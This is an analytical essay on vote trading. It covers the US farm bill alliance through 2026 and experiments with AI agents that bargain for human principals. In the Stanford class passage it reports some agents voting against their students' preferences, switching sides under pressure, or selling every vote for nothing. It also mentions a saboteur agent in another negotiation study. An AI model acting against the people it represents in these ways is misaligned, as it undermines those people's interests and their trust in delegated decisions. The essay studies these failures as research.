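Dishonesty also weakens the case for unanimity. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) analyses a game in which one person proposes a deal to two others, each of whom privately knows what they would get if the talks failed. In this game, the proposer has to offer the two more under unanimity, because each benefits from seeming able to do well without a deal. Under majority rule, the proposer could turn to the other one instead. The high scores for unanimity in Charroin and Vanberg's simulation depend on everyone's payoffs being known, and Charroin and Vanberg leave private information to future work.

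Voting systems can discourage exaggeration by giving each person a fixed number of votes to spread over several issues. A person who puts extra votes on rents has fewer left for irrigation, so claiming to care intensely about everything achieves nothing. Casella and Macé review such systems and find them more promising than vote trading or markets for votes, though they expect only a modest improvement on majority rule. An agent could still help its principal decide how to divide the votes, and it would not need to find a trading partner or believe what another agent told it.

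## The US farm bill and why some cross-issue deals last

Charroin and Vanberg's laboratory groups broke up after every round, so none of their deals had to last. In the US Congress, rural and urban members have kept one deal going, with interruptions, for about sixty years. Rural members vote for food aid to poor households, and urban members vote for payments to farmers. Congress is supposed to renew both every five years in a large law called the farm bill. This case is relevant to the last step of the conjecture because opponents of food aid have twice offered rural members better terms. Most rural Republicans accepted both times, but only the second offer became law.

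### A trade that became a package

By the early 1960s farming districts were losing people and seats, and supporters of crop price bills struggled to find a majority in the House of Representatives. Urban Democrats, led on this issue by Leonor Sullivan of Missouri, wanted a permanent food stamp programme to help poor households buy food. On 8 April 1964 the House passed food stamps by 229 to 189 and support for wheat and cotton growers by 211 to 203. The two groups had explicitly traded votes, and each had to trust the other, because nothing obliged members to vote for their partners' bill once their own had passed.

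In *Logrolling in an Institutional Context* (1986), the political scientist John Ferejohn sought to explain the trade's survival by the way Congress organises its work as well as by what members wanted. An important change came in 1973, when Congress put farm subsidies and food stamps into a single law, the Agriculture and Consumer Protection Act, and renewed both for four years. Members who wanted either programme now had to vote for the other as well, and both groups had to negotiate renewal at the same time. Most farm bills since then have covered both programmes.

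A hypothetical legislature of 100 members shows why the package passes and where it is weak. Crop payments are worth 5 to each rural member, food aid is worth 5 to each urban member, and each program is worth −2 to every other member. The budget cutters want neither program.

| Outcome | 30 rural members | 40 urban members | 30 budget cutters | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
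| Neither programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Both programmes | 3 | 3 | −4 | Rural and urban, 70 votes |
| Crop payments only | 5 | −2 | −2 | Rural and budget cutters, 60 votes |
| Neither programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | Urban and budget cutters, 70 votes |

Crop payments and food aid would each fail on their own, but together they pass easily. The budget cutters can then break up the alliance by offering to keep the crop payments and drop food aid. If rural members accept, they risk losing the crop payments in the next vote. This is a majority cycle like the ones in Riker and Brams's example, so these members' preferences can't explain why the actual farm bill deal has lasted.

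### The House splits the bill

The budget cutters' offer reached the House floor in 2013. In June the House rejected a bill combining farm programmes and food aid. The bill would have cut about $20 billion over ten years from food stamps, which Congress had renamed the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) in 2008. Many conservative Republicans thought the cut was too small, and most Democrats thought it was too large. Republican leaders then split the bill in two. The House passed the farm programmes in July without a single Democratic vote, and in September it passed a food aid bill with cuts of about $39 billion.

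| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 1964 | House: food stamps | 229–189 |
| 8 April 1964 | House: wheat and cotton support | 211–203 |
| 20 June 2013 | House: combined farm bill | 195–234 |
| 11 July 2013 | House: farm programmes alone | 216–208 |
| 19 September 2013 | House: food aid alone, with cuts | 217–210 |
| 29 January 2014 | House: recombined farm bill | 251–166 |
| 12 December 2018 | House: combined farm bill | 369–47 |
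| 30 April 2026 | House: combined farm bill | 224–200 |
| 6 August 2026 | Senate committee: combined farm bill | 10–11 |
| September 2026 | Senate committee: combined farm bill | 12–11 |

Democrats controlled the Senate and the presidency in 2013, and they would not accept farm programmes without food aid. House and Senate negotiators recombined the programmes, with SNAP cuts of about $8 billion, and the bill became law in February 2014. Rural Republicans had taken the better offer in the House, but the people who made it could not get it enacted.

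The prospect of reverting to old farm laws also helped bring the two sides back together. When a farm bill expires without a replacement, some crop and dairy supports revert to laws from 1938 and 1949, which could push the price of milk far above its usual level. Almost nobody in Congress wants that. The House's farm-only bill would have replaced those laws with its own crop provisions, which would not have expired, so rural members would have had much less need to ask urban members for votes every few years. The 2014 law kept the 1938 and 1949 laws as the fallback.

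### The second offer

In 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. They passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, which usually means votes from both parties. The act passed the Senate 51 to 50 after the vice president broke the tie, and no Democrat supported it.

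The law separated the two halves of the old bargain. It raised the reference prices below which the government pays farmers and made more acres eligible, according to the House Agriculture Committee's summary of the 2026 bill. It also extended the main crop payments through the 2031 harvest. But it cut SNAP benefits by $187 billion over ten years, according to NOTUS's *The House Passed Its Farm Bill After a Republican Schism Over Ethanol*, and required many states to start paying part of the cost.

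This last change became the main dispute of 2026. The federal government pays for all SNAP benefits and half of the states' administrative costs, a total of $101.7 billion in fiscal 2025. From fiscal 2028, a state that makes errors in 6 per cent or more of its payments would have to cover up to 15 per cent of its benefits. Only ten states had a lower error rate, according to The Highland County Press' *New version of farm bill delays Republicans' SNAP changes by two years*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the change could save the federal government up to $41 billion over ten years.

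The coalition that had held out in 2014 gave way the second time. Outsiders offered rural members crop payments without requiring the usual support for food aid in return, and this time they had enough votes to deliver them. The reversal shown in the last row of the hypothetical table did not follow, because repealing a law requires both chambers and normally the president's signature. The many stages at which someone can block a bill protect existing law, which now includes part of the new deal.

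### Bargaining again in 2026

The farm bill that came to the House in 2026 had fewer of the usual rewards for farmers. The Fence Post's *Thompson releases farm bill text, summaries* notes that some people called it the "skinny" farm bill because the 2025 law had already increased crop subsidies and crop insurance. It still ran to 802 pages. Fourteen Democrats helped pass it, but most Democrats opposed it because it did not restore SNAP benefits.

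The Senate Agriculture Committee rejected its own version in August, when two Republicans were absent and every Democrat present voted no. The Democrats said they supported much of the bill, and the committee had just added 18 Democratic amendments and 16 Republican ones by voice vote. But they wanted a two-year delay before states had to share SNAP costs, and the Republican chairman, John Boozman, offered one year. Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026) quotes Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had worked on seven farm bills since 1992, saying this was the first he could recall without support from both parties.

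Boozman's bill passed the committee in September, again with no Democratic votes, after the Republican Mitch McConnell returned (Magnuson, 2026, *Ag Committee advances Farm Bill 2.0 to uncertain future in full Senate*). It still needed 60 votes in the full Senate. Then the Democrats won the November midterm elections, which left Republicans only a few weeks to pass a bill on their own terms. Republicans changed position and accepted the second year of delay after the elections, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026).

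On 6 December the four leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees, two from each party, published a joint farm bill text. It would renew SNAP and the farm programmes for five years and delay until fiscal 2030 the requirement that states pay a share of SNAP benefits. It would also let petrol stations sell E15, a fuel with 15 per cent ethanol, all year, which corn growers have long wanted. Congress had not voted on the text by the next day, when MPR News published *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026).

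The House Freedom Caucus, a group of more than 30 conservative Republicans, already opposed the deal and called the delay "unacceptable". If 30 of the Republicans who voted for the April bill voted against the new one and the rest of their party voted as before, the new bill would need at least 33 Democrats to pass. That would again require the old alliance of rural and urban members, though on much worse terms for food aid than before 2025. The progressive Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counted 5.7 million people who had already lost SNAP benefits, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026).

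The Senate's voting threshold probably explains much of this sequence. In the same Congress, with nearly the same members, Republicans cut food aid when they needed 51 votes and made some concessions when they needed 60. The elections mattered too, but Boozman had already offered a one-year delay in August. This pattern fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that a higher threshold protects people who would otherwise be left out of a deal.

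### Needing the same partners again

Rural members need urban votes to reach the threshold, but that does not explain why either group would keep a promise after getting what it wanted. One explanation, from Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden's *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions* (2000), is that legislators who expect to trade again have a reason to support their partners' bills, since anyone who breaks a promise may be left out of later deals.

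In the hypothetical legislature, a rural member gets 3 from each farm bill that includes both programmes. A member who takes the budget cutters' offer gets 5 once, then nothing if urban members refuse ever to trade again. If δ is the weight the member puts on the next farm bill compared with this one, staying loyal is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which is at least 5 when δ is 0.4 or more.

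A weight of 0.4 is harder to reach than it sounds because farm bills are five years apart. A member who sees a 90 per cent chance each year of still being in office with the same partners gives the next bill a weight of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and stays loyal. At 80 per cent a year, the weight is 0.33 and the member defects. Delegate agents that traded every week would hardly discount the next deal, so repeated dealing could support their bargains far more easily than it supports a farm bill.

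For the farm bill, the theory predicts that each side will keep the deal while it expects to need the other, that a side will defect when it can win alone, and that the other side will then retaliate. Events since 2025 roughly match this. Republicans acted alone when they could, and Senate Democrats then voted against a bill they mostly liked. It is less clear that the Democrats were retaliating. They asked for one more year of delay, which amounted to a small part of what the 2025 law had taken from food aid. Ordinary bargaining over a bill that needed their votes would have looked much the same.

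The sudden change after the midterms is also consistent with either account. Republicans would soon need Democrats for every farm bill, which gave them a reason to repair the relationship. They also faced a worse deal if they waited until January.

### Committees and the order of votes

In *Why So Much Stability?* (1981), Tullock asked why legislatures seem so stable when theory predicts endless cycles. His answer relied heavily on vote trading, which, as earlier sections showed, has trouble producing stability. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast replied the same year, in *Structure-Induced Equilibrium and Legislative Choice*, that legislatures restrict which alternatives members can put to a vote. Committees decide which bills reach the floor, and rules limit the amendments members can offer there.

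In the hypothetical legislature, a committee could send only the combined bill to the floor, under a rule that forbids removing food aid. Members would then have to choose between both programmes and neither, and 70 would choose both. A majority would still prefer crop payments alone, but they could not vote for that option.

On this view, the package should break up whenever someone can get a separate vote on one of its parts, and this has happened several times in the House. The 2013 split began when leaders put the farm programmes to a separate vote. In April 2026 the House allowed a separate vote on provisions in the committee's bill that would have limited states' control over pesticide labels. Farm groups had wanted the provisions, but members removed them by 280 to 142 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7567*, 2026).

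Weingast and William Marshall extended the argument in *The Industrial Organization of Congress* (1988). They start from the problem that the two halves of a trade often take effect at different times. Suppose one member votes for a dam in return for another's vote for a yearly subsidy. Once the dam is built, the member who wanted it can vote to end the subsidy. Weingast and Marshall argue that members of Congress deal with this by trading control over subjects instead of votes. Members seek seats on the committees that matter most to their districts, and each committee can block bills on its own subject, including bills to repeal benefits its members have already won.

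The agriculture committees also control SNAP, which makes the farm bill an unusual case. Urban members who want to protect food aid have to deal with a committee full of members from farming areas, and those members can't easily repeal food aid without losing urban votes for crop payments. If Weingast and Marshall are right, the deal will last as long as these committees control both subjects. The December 2026 text partly supports their argument, because the leaders of the same two committees rebuilt the alliance after their parties had failed to agree for months.

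But the committees did not protect the bargain when party leaders wanted to change it. In 2013 House leaders split a bill that the Agriculture Committee had written as a package. In 2025 the budget plan required the same committee to find at least $230 billion in savings, and SNAP was the only programme under its control large enough to supply most of that. Riker had pointed out the general difficulty in 1980: legislators choose their own rules, so a majority that dislikes the results can change the rules as well. Procedure slows the cycle down, which may be enough for a coalition to last several years, but it can't hold a coalition together against a determined majority.

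### Parties and ideologies

Political parties may enforce bargains among their own members. In *A Model of Political Parties* (2004), the economist Gilat Levy assumes that voters don't believe a lone politician who promises anything other than the policy he or she prefers. A party can make a wider range of believable promises because its members have different preferences and can hold one another to a compromise. Levy finds that parties change the result only when politics involves several issues. For example, a rural member and an urban member of the same party can offer voters a combination of crop payments and food aid that neither could credibly promise alone.

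If Levy is right, a trade between groups should be safest when both belong to the same party. The farm bill fits this prediction better than it fits the earlier ones. In 1964 Democrats represented both poor city districts and much of the rural South, and they voted 216 to 26 for food stamps while Republicans voted 163 to 13 against. Most farming districts have since moved to the Republicans, so a deal once made inside one party now has to cross party lines. Both attempts to split the package came after that change. The 2025 law was a bargain among Republicans that gave rural members crop payments and conservatives cuts to food aid.

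A smaller bargain in 2026 followed the same pattern. Republicans from corn states wanted the House farm bill to allow year-round sales of E15, while others, from districts with small refineries, threatened to vote against any bill that did. Party leaders removed the provision and promised a separate vote in May. The corn-state members gave up their leverage in return for that promise, and the House held the vote. The episode also shows that a package can become too large, since adding an item may drive away more supporters than it attracts.

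Kathleen Bawn gives ideology a similar role in *Constructing "Us"* (1999), treating it as a long-running bargain among people who care about different things. Each supports the others on issues where they have little at stake themselves, and expects the same in return. Over time a position on food aid becomes part of what it means to be a liberal or a conservative, and members stop working out whether each vote benefits them. Such a coalition should survive even when a member gains nothing from it for years. Its members should also turn down outside offers, because accepting would mean voting against their own side.

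Bawn's account helps explain why many rural Republicans voted for the 2025 SNAP cuts even though a large number of families in the places they represent use the programme. Simple exchange does not explain this, since a member who only traded favours might have defended both programmes. But party leaders were also pressing these members to vote for the cuts, and Levy's theory predicts those votes too. The farm bill can't separate the two explanations, because party and ideology now divide members of Congress along nearly the same line.

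The food-aid bargain lasted longest when it joined people who disagreed about much else. It never turned its members into a permanent majority, and urban and rural members kept opposing each other over guns, taxes and civil rights. The coalition behind the 2025 law agreed on many more issues, so it is closer to the durable majority that the larger conjecture describes, although it lost an election the following year.

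### How much vote trading goes on in Congress

The trade in the farm bill is visible because both halves are in the same law, but most vote trades are much harder to see. A traded vote looks like a sincere one in the official record, and legislators may keep the trade quiet because voters could resent it. Secrecy also makes trades harder to enforce, because a member whose partner breaks a promise can't complain in public. Outsiders may hear of a deal only from its opponents. For example, the 2025 law gives states with the highest error rates, including Alaska, an extra year before they have to pay for SNAP. Roll Call reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said Republicans added this to win the vote of Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, but the official record of the vote shows only that the bill passed.

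Casella and Macé note that researchers have no direct measure of vote trading and must infer it from other data. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, made the broadest attempt, using more than 9 million votes cast in Congress over 40 years. They looked for pairs of legislators who each voted against their usual position to help the other, in these steps:

1. They used votes decided by wide margins to place each legislator on a single scale, roughly from left to right. They assumed that people vote sincerely when the result is not in doubt.
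2. They used that scale to predict the chance that each legislator would vote yes on each bill decided by five votes or fewer.
3. They counted a yes vote as a deviation if the predicted chance was low, and treated the bill's sponsors as the people it helped.
4. They looked for deviations in return, where the sponsor had cast an unlikely yes vote for a bill sponsored by the first legislator.

Some of these matches would occur by chance. To allow for this, Guerrero and Matter simulated legislators who deviate at random, with the predicted probabilities, and compared the results with the real record. If W is the number of deviations and R the number of legislators with at least one that someone returned, the measured rate of trading is t = 2R/W. With t₀ as the average rate in the simulations, their index is

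(t − t₀)/(1 − t₀).

An index of zero means no more mutual help than chance would produce. For example, if t were 0.12 and t₀ were 0.10, the index would be about 0.02, close to the Senate's actual average.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Average index | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Legislators with an apparent trade | 140 (37%) | 538 (31%) |
| Bills affected | 173 (6.0%) | 228 (2.1%) |
| Apparently traded votes | 810 | 4,114 |
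| Share of trades between parties | 63% | 42% |
| Average years between trades | 4.8 | 4.2 |

By this measure, about a third of legislators traded votes at some point, but traded votes made up less than one in a thousand of all votes cast. The measure could count only yes votes on very close bills, and Congress decides few bills by five votes or fewer, so the low figure doesn't show that trading is rare.

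Guerrero and Matter suggest that senators trade more because their six-year terms give them time to build trust. The long gap between trades fits both this explanation and Carrubba and Volden's emphasis on future dealings. But nobody knows which vote repaid which, so the gap is an average over all possible pairs of votes and may be a poor guide to how long legislators wait for repayment.

The method is also less reliable on issues that cut across the left–right scale, which matter most here. Two members from farming states in different parties may each vote for the other's farm bill because both bills help their own voters. The method counts these votes as a trade because both deviate from what the scale predicts, even though neither member gave anything up. The random simulations don't remove this error because they treat each deviation as independent of the others.

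Successful packages can cause the opposite error, in which a real trade is missed. In 2018 the House passed the farm bill by 369 to 47, with rural and urban members supporting programmes that many of them would have rejected separately. Under Guerrero and Matter's rule, this wide margin is evidence of sincere voting. They acknowledge that their method does not detect trades made through packages or deals that legislators strike before a vote.

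In *Logrolling in Congress* (2023), Marco Battaglini, Valerio Leone Sciabolazza and Eleonora Patacchini look for trades among members who already know each other, using connections made in their school years and votes within the same bill over five Congresses. Connected members tend to vote together, and how strongly they do so depends on how important the bill is to each member's own agenda. Friendship or a shared background might explain why two members generally agree, but it would less easily explain why one follows the other mainly when the other has more at stake. This approach gives better evidence of exchange than counting unusual votes, though it can't show how often members without such connections trade.

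Guerrero and Matter also found that trading fell sharply in the most recent Congresses they studied, when the parties had moved far apart. Trading fell within parties as well as between them. Guerrero and Matter suggest that the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, made cooperation among Republicans harder. The farm bill's troubles from 2013 onwards fit this decline. Another possible explanation is that legislators moved some of their trades from separate bills into large packages such as the 2025 budget law, where they could not be detected with this method.

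## A student legislature run by AI agents

Free Systems describes a 2026 Stanford class exercise in which AI agents traded votes on behalf of thirty undergraduates, who could watch the trades on a screen. Guerrero and Matter, by contrast, had to infer vote trades in Congress from unusual votes. Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Graduate School of Business, ran the class with Madeleine Mayhew and Piper Fleming.

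In an interview for *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall explained why people might want such agents. Most people are too busy to follow local politics, Hall said, so a small and often extreme minority captures school board meetings and primary elections. A "digital twin" that shared a person's views could follow politics for them and narrow this gap in participation.

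### Teaching an agent to vote

Before the class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, which are measures that a company's investors vote on. Nobody told them that these votes would later serve as a test. Each student then talked to an AI agent about how they would vote and why. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Fleming's software saved each student's answers in a file and added it to the agent's instructions, so the agents learned about their students without further training.

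Two agents later matched their students on all ten proposals. One of these students noticed after about twenty questions that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked it for ten questions she would find really hard. The other answered only a few questions but told his agent to argue with his answers. Other students wrote general rules with exceptions, asked their agents what they had assumed about them, or had them read the newsletters the students followed.

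On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time. Coin flips would rarely do that well over about 300 votes, but beating them is a low standard. Free Systems does not report how an agent would have scored if it had copied the class majority or had no interview to work from.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the two perfect scores. If every agent had a 62 per cent chance of being right on each proposal, two or more of the thirty would get a perfect score only about one time in forty. Some agents probably represented their students better than others. But those two students may have been easier to predict, and anyone who looks for a winning method after seeing the scores is likely to find one, even if it didn't affect the results.

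### A hundred tokens each

A week later the agents met in a virtual chamber to vote on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens, which it could offer to other agents for their votes. The tokens were a *numeraire* (money or tokens that everyone accepts), so an agent didn't need to find a partner who both wanted its vote and had a vote it wanted. It could sell its vote on one proposal to any other agent and use the tokens to buy a different agent's vote on another.

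Every turn, each agent received the full history, the current tally, the offers made to it and the deals already in force. It could make public statements. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software cast the promised vote whatever the agent decided later. Students could read their own agent's reasoning but could not overrule it.

One agent traded much as the theory recommends. It sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about, then spent tokens on the two he cared about more. The student thought this was what he would have wanted from a strategic legislator. Nobody had instructed the agent to trade by importance, and Hall, Fleming and Mayhew accept that its trading pattern may have been a fluke. Another agent sold its vote on all three proposals, and its student got nothing in return because the tokens had no value once the session ended.

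Many agents traded for the votes of others that were already voting their way. Under Riker and Brams's rule, such a trade gains nothing unless it changes a result. In this chamber it could still help, because a deal fixed the ally's vote and kept an opponent from trading for it. But the Stanford team saw no sign that the agents were working out which votes were worth trading for.

Two students fared badly. One student's agent voted against the student's preferences on all three proposals without giving a clear reason, and persuaded nobody to make a deal with it. The other student's agent changed sides on the proposal that student cared about most.

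### How much of this was ordinary error

The first of these failures is less surprising given the 62 per cent average. An agent that is wrong 38 per cent of the time will be wrong on all three proposals about once in eighteen attempts. In a class of thirty, one or two agents would do this without any bargaining. The student's agent may have misunderstood her from the start.

In the second case, however, the agent changed its vote during the session. Its student suspected that she had not given it enough detail to defend her position under social pressure. That is plausible, but Free Systems does not establish whether the agent gave way to an argument, sold its vote or misread the proposal.

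Errors of this size can also change the result of a vote. In the earlier district of 100 voters, 60 wanted the harbour. If each voter's agent had a 62 per cent chance of voting as that voter would, the harbour would get about 52 votes on average and would lose outright more than a quarter of the time. The chamber's proposals had divided the class more closely than 60 to 40, so the agents could easily have reversed the students' majority before anyone traded a vote.

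This calculation assumes that the agents make their mistakes independently, which may be too optimistic. Hall told Gilson about a study of voting advice in Japan in which every model recommended the Japanese Communist Party to users with left-of-centre views. Major Japanese news outlets block AI models, while the party's newspaper keeps its archive open to them. Agents that share a model or a news source can all be wrong in the same direction, and a larger electorate does not cancel such errors.

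### Positions, trade-offs and limits

Hall, Fleming and Mayhew's main lesson is that an agent needs to know more than its principal's position on each issue. It also has to know which issues the principal would fight for, what they would give up to win those, and what they would never give up. Almost none of the students' agents had this information.

A short calculation shows how much the missing information matters. Suppose that winning issue 1 is worth u₁ to a principal and winning issue 2 is worth less, u₂. The agent arranges a trade that reverses the result on both, in order to win the one it thinks matters more. Let *s* be the chance that the agent has the principal's side right on any one issue, and *q* the chance that it ranks the two issues correctly. If its errors are independent, the principal's expected gain is

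(2*s* − 1)(2*q* − 1)(u₁ − u₂).

An agent that is always right gains the full difference. An agent that knows both positions but guesses at their importance gains nothing on average, however skilfully it bargains, because half its trades give up the more important issue. If *s* is 0.62, as in the class test, even a perfect ranking brings only 24 per cent of the possible gain. If *q* is also 0.62, the figure falls below 6 per cent. So the second step of the conjecture, that trades benefit the people party to them, can fail even when the agents are very good at finding them. The trade harms the people outside it whether or not the agents understood their principals.

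How much an agent has to learn depends on whether its principal's preferences are separable. If they are, ten issues require ten positions and ten weights. If they are not, the agent may have to rank up to 1,024 combinations of results. Weights alone are not enough in either case, because they imply that the agent should trade away any vote if it gets enough in return. A principal who would never support some measure needs an agent that refuses to trade that vote, and this rule may also help the agent resist clever arguments from other agents.

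People may not know what trade-offs they would accept. On many issues, students in the Stanford class were unsure what they thought, and they sometimes felt that they were letting Claude do the thinking. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew compare this with Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, in which he argued that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his effort. Trade-offs are probably harder to state than positions, since voters rarely have to choose between winning on rents and winning on irrigation. An agent would have to guess the trade-offs that were left unstated, and the person it represents would have trouble checking those guesses.

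Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a June 2026 field test that did collect intensities. Residents of a month-long community in California created 82 AI personas to divide $10,000 among 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, the personas estimated how much value each additional amount of money would add to a proposal, and a program combined these estimates into an allocation.

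The money was real, unlike Stanford's tokens, but the personas did not trade votes. They could exaggerate, as vote traders can. The residents did not confirm the allocation before it became final. One resident said their persona "did vote pretty much how I would have", and another corrected one of their persona's votes, but Cosmos Institute gives no overall measure of how well the personas represented people.

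### What other models do better

The Stanford chamber met once, with a small model and tokens that were worth nothing outside it. There was no control chamber in which agents could not trade, or knew their principals' priorities, so it is impossible to say what caused any of the behaviour. Hall wanted about twenty more runs that varied the number of proposals, the supply of tokens and whether code enforced the deals. No results from such runs appear to have been published by early December 2026. Much stronger models now exist, so the failures in the class are poor evidence of what current agents can do.

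In experiments with other models, Ali told the representatives exactly what each outcome was worth to their group. In the final 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the proposer's offers would have reduced a group's points 83 times, and that group's representative voted no every time. The result supports the Stanford team's diagnosis that their agents lacked information about what mattered, but it doesn't prove it, because Ali used a different model and showed each voter a direct comparison of its payoffs.

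A reasoning step helps Grok-4.1-Fast as well as GPT-5.4-Mini. In the five-party negotiations that Sarker and colleagues ran, it cut the rate at which Grok-4.1-Fast reached agreements below some party's minimum from 45.9 per cent to zero.

Recognising a pivotal vote seems to be harder. Many good proposals in those negotiations failed because of two no votes, one from the saboteur that secretly wanted no deal and one from a tough bargainer. The bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8 per cent of cases did it recognise in its private reasoning that its own vote would be decisive. The Stanford agents had similar trouble seeing which votes were worth buying.

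Instructions can reduce the problem, at least for some models. When Sarker and colleagues told Grok how to use what it had learned about the other parties, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points compared with games without trust scores. Gemini-2.5-Flash was better than Grok at identifying the saboteur but gained less. A platform could also have ordinary software calculate which votes are pivotal from the tally, which the Stanford agents already received.

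More capable models can agree easily without finding good deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) describes *AgenticPay*, a test of negotiations between buyers and sellers that includes 160 tasks. A Claude model came close to an efficient deal, one that leaves no further gain to share, in 21.2 per cent of them, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5 per cent. Each reached a deal that was both efficient and fair less than 9 per cent of the time. Those models are some months old, and haggling over a purchase differs from trading votes, but the results suggest that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that principals benefit.

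### Agents trained to hold a position

In *Digital Pantheon*, a simulation of Flemish coalition talks, researchers at Ghent University trained agents in four steps to try to stop them from giving way. They argue that the usual training of language models makes them neutral and agreeable, so a model that is only instructed to play a party tends to drift towards consensus.

1. They used each party's 2019 manifesto to write questions that a citizen might ask. Each question came with an answer in the party's voice and a rejected answer, which was either noncommittal or took an opposing view.
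2. They trained a copy of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on the party's answers, then trained it to prefer those answers to the rejected ones.
3. During the talks, software gave each agent up to five relevant manifesto passages per turn, as limits on what it could concede.
4. A *formateur*, the person who leads coalition talks in Belgium, drafted an agreement and revised it over four rounds. The largest party's trained model played this part, with instructions to act as a neutral broker.

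The three parties that formed the real government negotiated 22 policy topics, and the researchers ran the simulation three times. Another model then traced about 876 policy points per run back to the manifestos and checked whether each appeared in the agreement the real parties adopted.

| Origin of the policy point | Share of all points | Found at least partly in the real agreement |
|---|---|---|
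| Manifesto position, intact | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| Manifesto position, weakened | 13.7% | 46.8% |
| Competing manifesto positions, combined | 13.7% | 58.9% |
| No manifesto source, present before the talks | 6.8% | 40.8% |
| No manifesto source, invented during the talks | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| All points | 100% | 45.8% |

About six in ten of the points that came from a manifesto were unchanged after the talks, so these agents mostly held their positions. The training may not be the reason, since the manifesto passages in each agent's instructions might have been enough by themselves, and the researchers did not run the talks with untrained models to compare. The match with the real agreement is also hard to interpret, because Gemma 3 came out years after 2019 and its training data may have included the agreement.

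The invented points are a more serious problem for a delegate. One agreement set a target that no party had proposed, of spending 1.15 per cent of national income on education. Code that enforced such an agreement would bind people to promises that neither they nor their partners had asked for.

The largest party, the N-VA, held half of the coalition's seats but had 40 per cent of the influence on the researchers' scale. The scale gives three points for an intact position, two for a weakened one and one for a share in a combination. In early tests, an untrained *formateur*, the model that writes the draft, favoured the moderate parties, so whoever supplies that model has some power to set the agenda.

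The researchers call the combined points logrolling, but most of these are better described as compromise within a topic. In a vote trade, one party would get its way on housing and another on energy, and both results would appear in the table's first row. The influence scale also counts every point equally, so it cannot show whether a party gave up something minor to win something important. Training an agent to defend its whole manifesto could make trading harder, because an agent that won't give up any of its promises has nothing to offer in exchange.

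Agents without such training don't always give way, either. The four small models in *PoliticalSim* played legislators who stated a position, read eight colleagues' statements and then voted. Only 1.5 to 5.2 per cent of those who had taken a side voted differently from their stated position. One round of short statements is milder pressure, though, than a chamber full of agents offering deals.

### Coalitions that never had to last

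Neither the Stanford chamber nor *Digital Pantheon* tests whether a coalition holds together over many votes. At Stanford, each deal ended with the vote it covered, and the software cast that vote. The exercise therefore shows that code can make an agent keep one promise, but not whether the agent would have kept it if it had received a better offer. In *Digital Pantheon*, the simulated Flemish parties never have to vote for one another's policies, and no opposition party tries to split them.

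Hall had earlier run a longer experiment with Claude agents that had assigned goals instead of real principals. In each session they divided a fixed pool of tokens that was too small to satisfy everyone, and they wrote their own constitution over the course of the experiment. After twelve sessions the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents were spending nearly all their debating time on procedural amendments. Shepsle and Weingast argued that procedure can keep a legislature's bargains stable, but Free Systems does not report whether any alliance among these agents lasted from one session to the next.

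A direct test would keep the same agents and principals together for dozens of votes and let outsiders offer coalition members better terms. Running it with and without code that enforces promises would show how much of the coalition's loyalty depended on enforcement. The principals could also review the offers their agents turned down and say which they would have accepted.

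## Agents that barter, use a market or follow a mediator

The Stanford agents paid for votes with tokens. Suitable partners are much rarer in barter, where members trade votes for votes. Suppose a committee has ten issues, and each member badly wants to win one and would give up only one other. If these priorities are random, only one potential partner in 90 wants the vote a member is offering and would give up the vote that member needs. The two must also disagree on both issues, which lowers the chance to one in 360 if opinions are evenly divided. A member who could pay in tokens would need only an opponent willing to give up the issue that member wants to win, and about one in 20 of the other members would qualify.

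Trading in rings of three or more offers a way round this. One member gives a vote to a second, who gives one to a third, who gives one to the first. But the number of possible trades grows quickly with the size of the ring. Twelve traders form 66 pairs, 440 possible rings of three and 2,970 rings of four. Software that knew everyone's priorities could check all of these almost instantly, but agents that must discover the priorities by negotiating have a much harder task.

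### A barter economy of language models

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan, who writes about AI, and the economist Alex Imas tried this with what they called state-of-the-art agents. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. It succeeded if it got the good it wanted. Krishnan and Imas compared four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it allowed | Result |
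|---|---|---|
| Barter | Swaps between agents | Worked in the smallest groups, but fewer than half the trades succeeded by 8 to 12 agents |
| Central planner | A hub with full information | Slightly better than barter |
| Credit | IOUs between agents | A few more trades, but no success in larger groups |
| Exchange | Bids and offers in money | 100 per cent success |

The agents never passed IOUs on as money, although they could explain in conversation why money would help. With eight agents, the exchange handled only 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages. Its prices stayed fixed, and Krishnan and Imas warn that a real market would run less smoothly.

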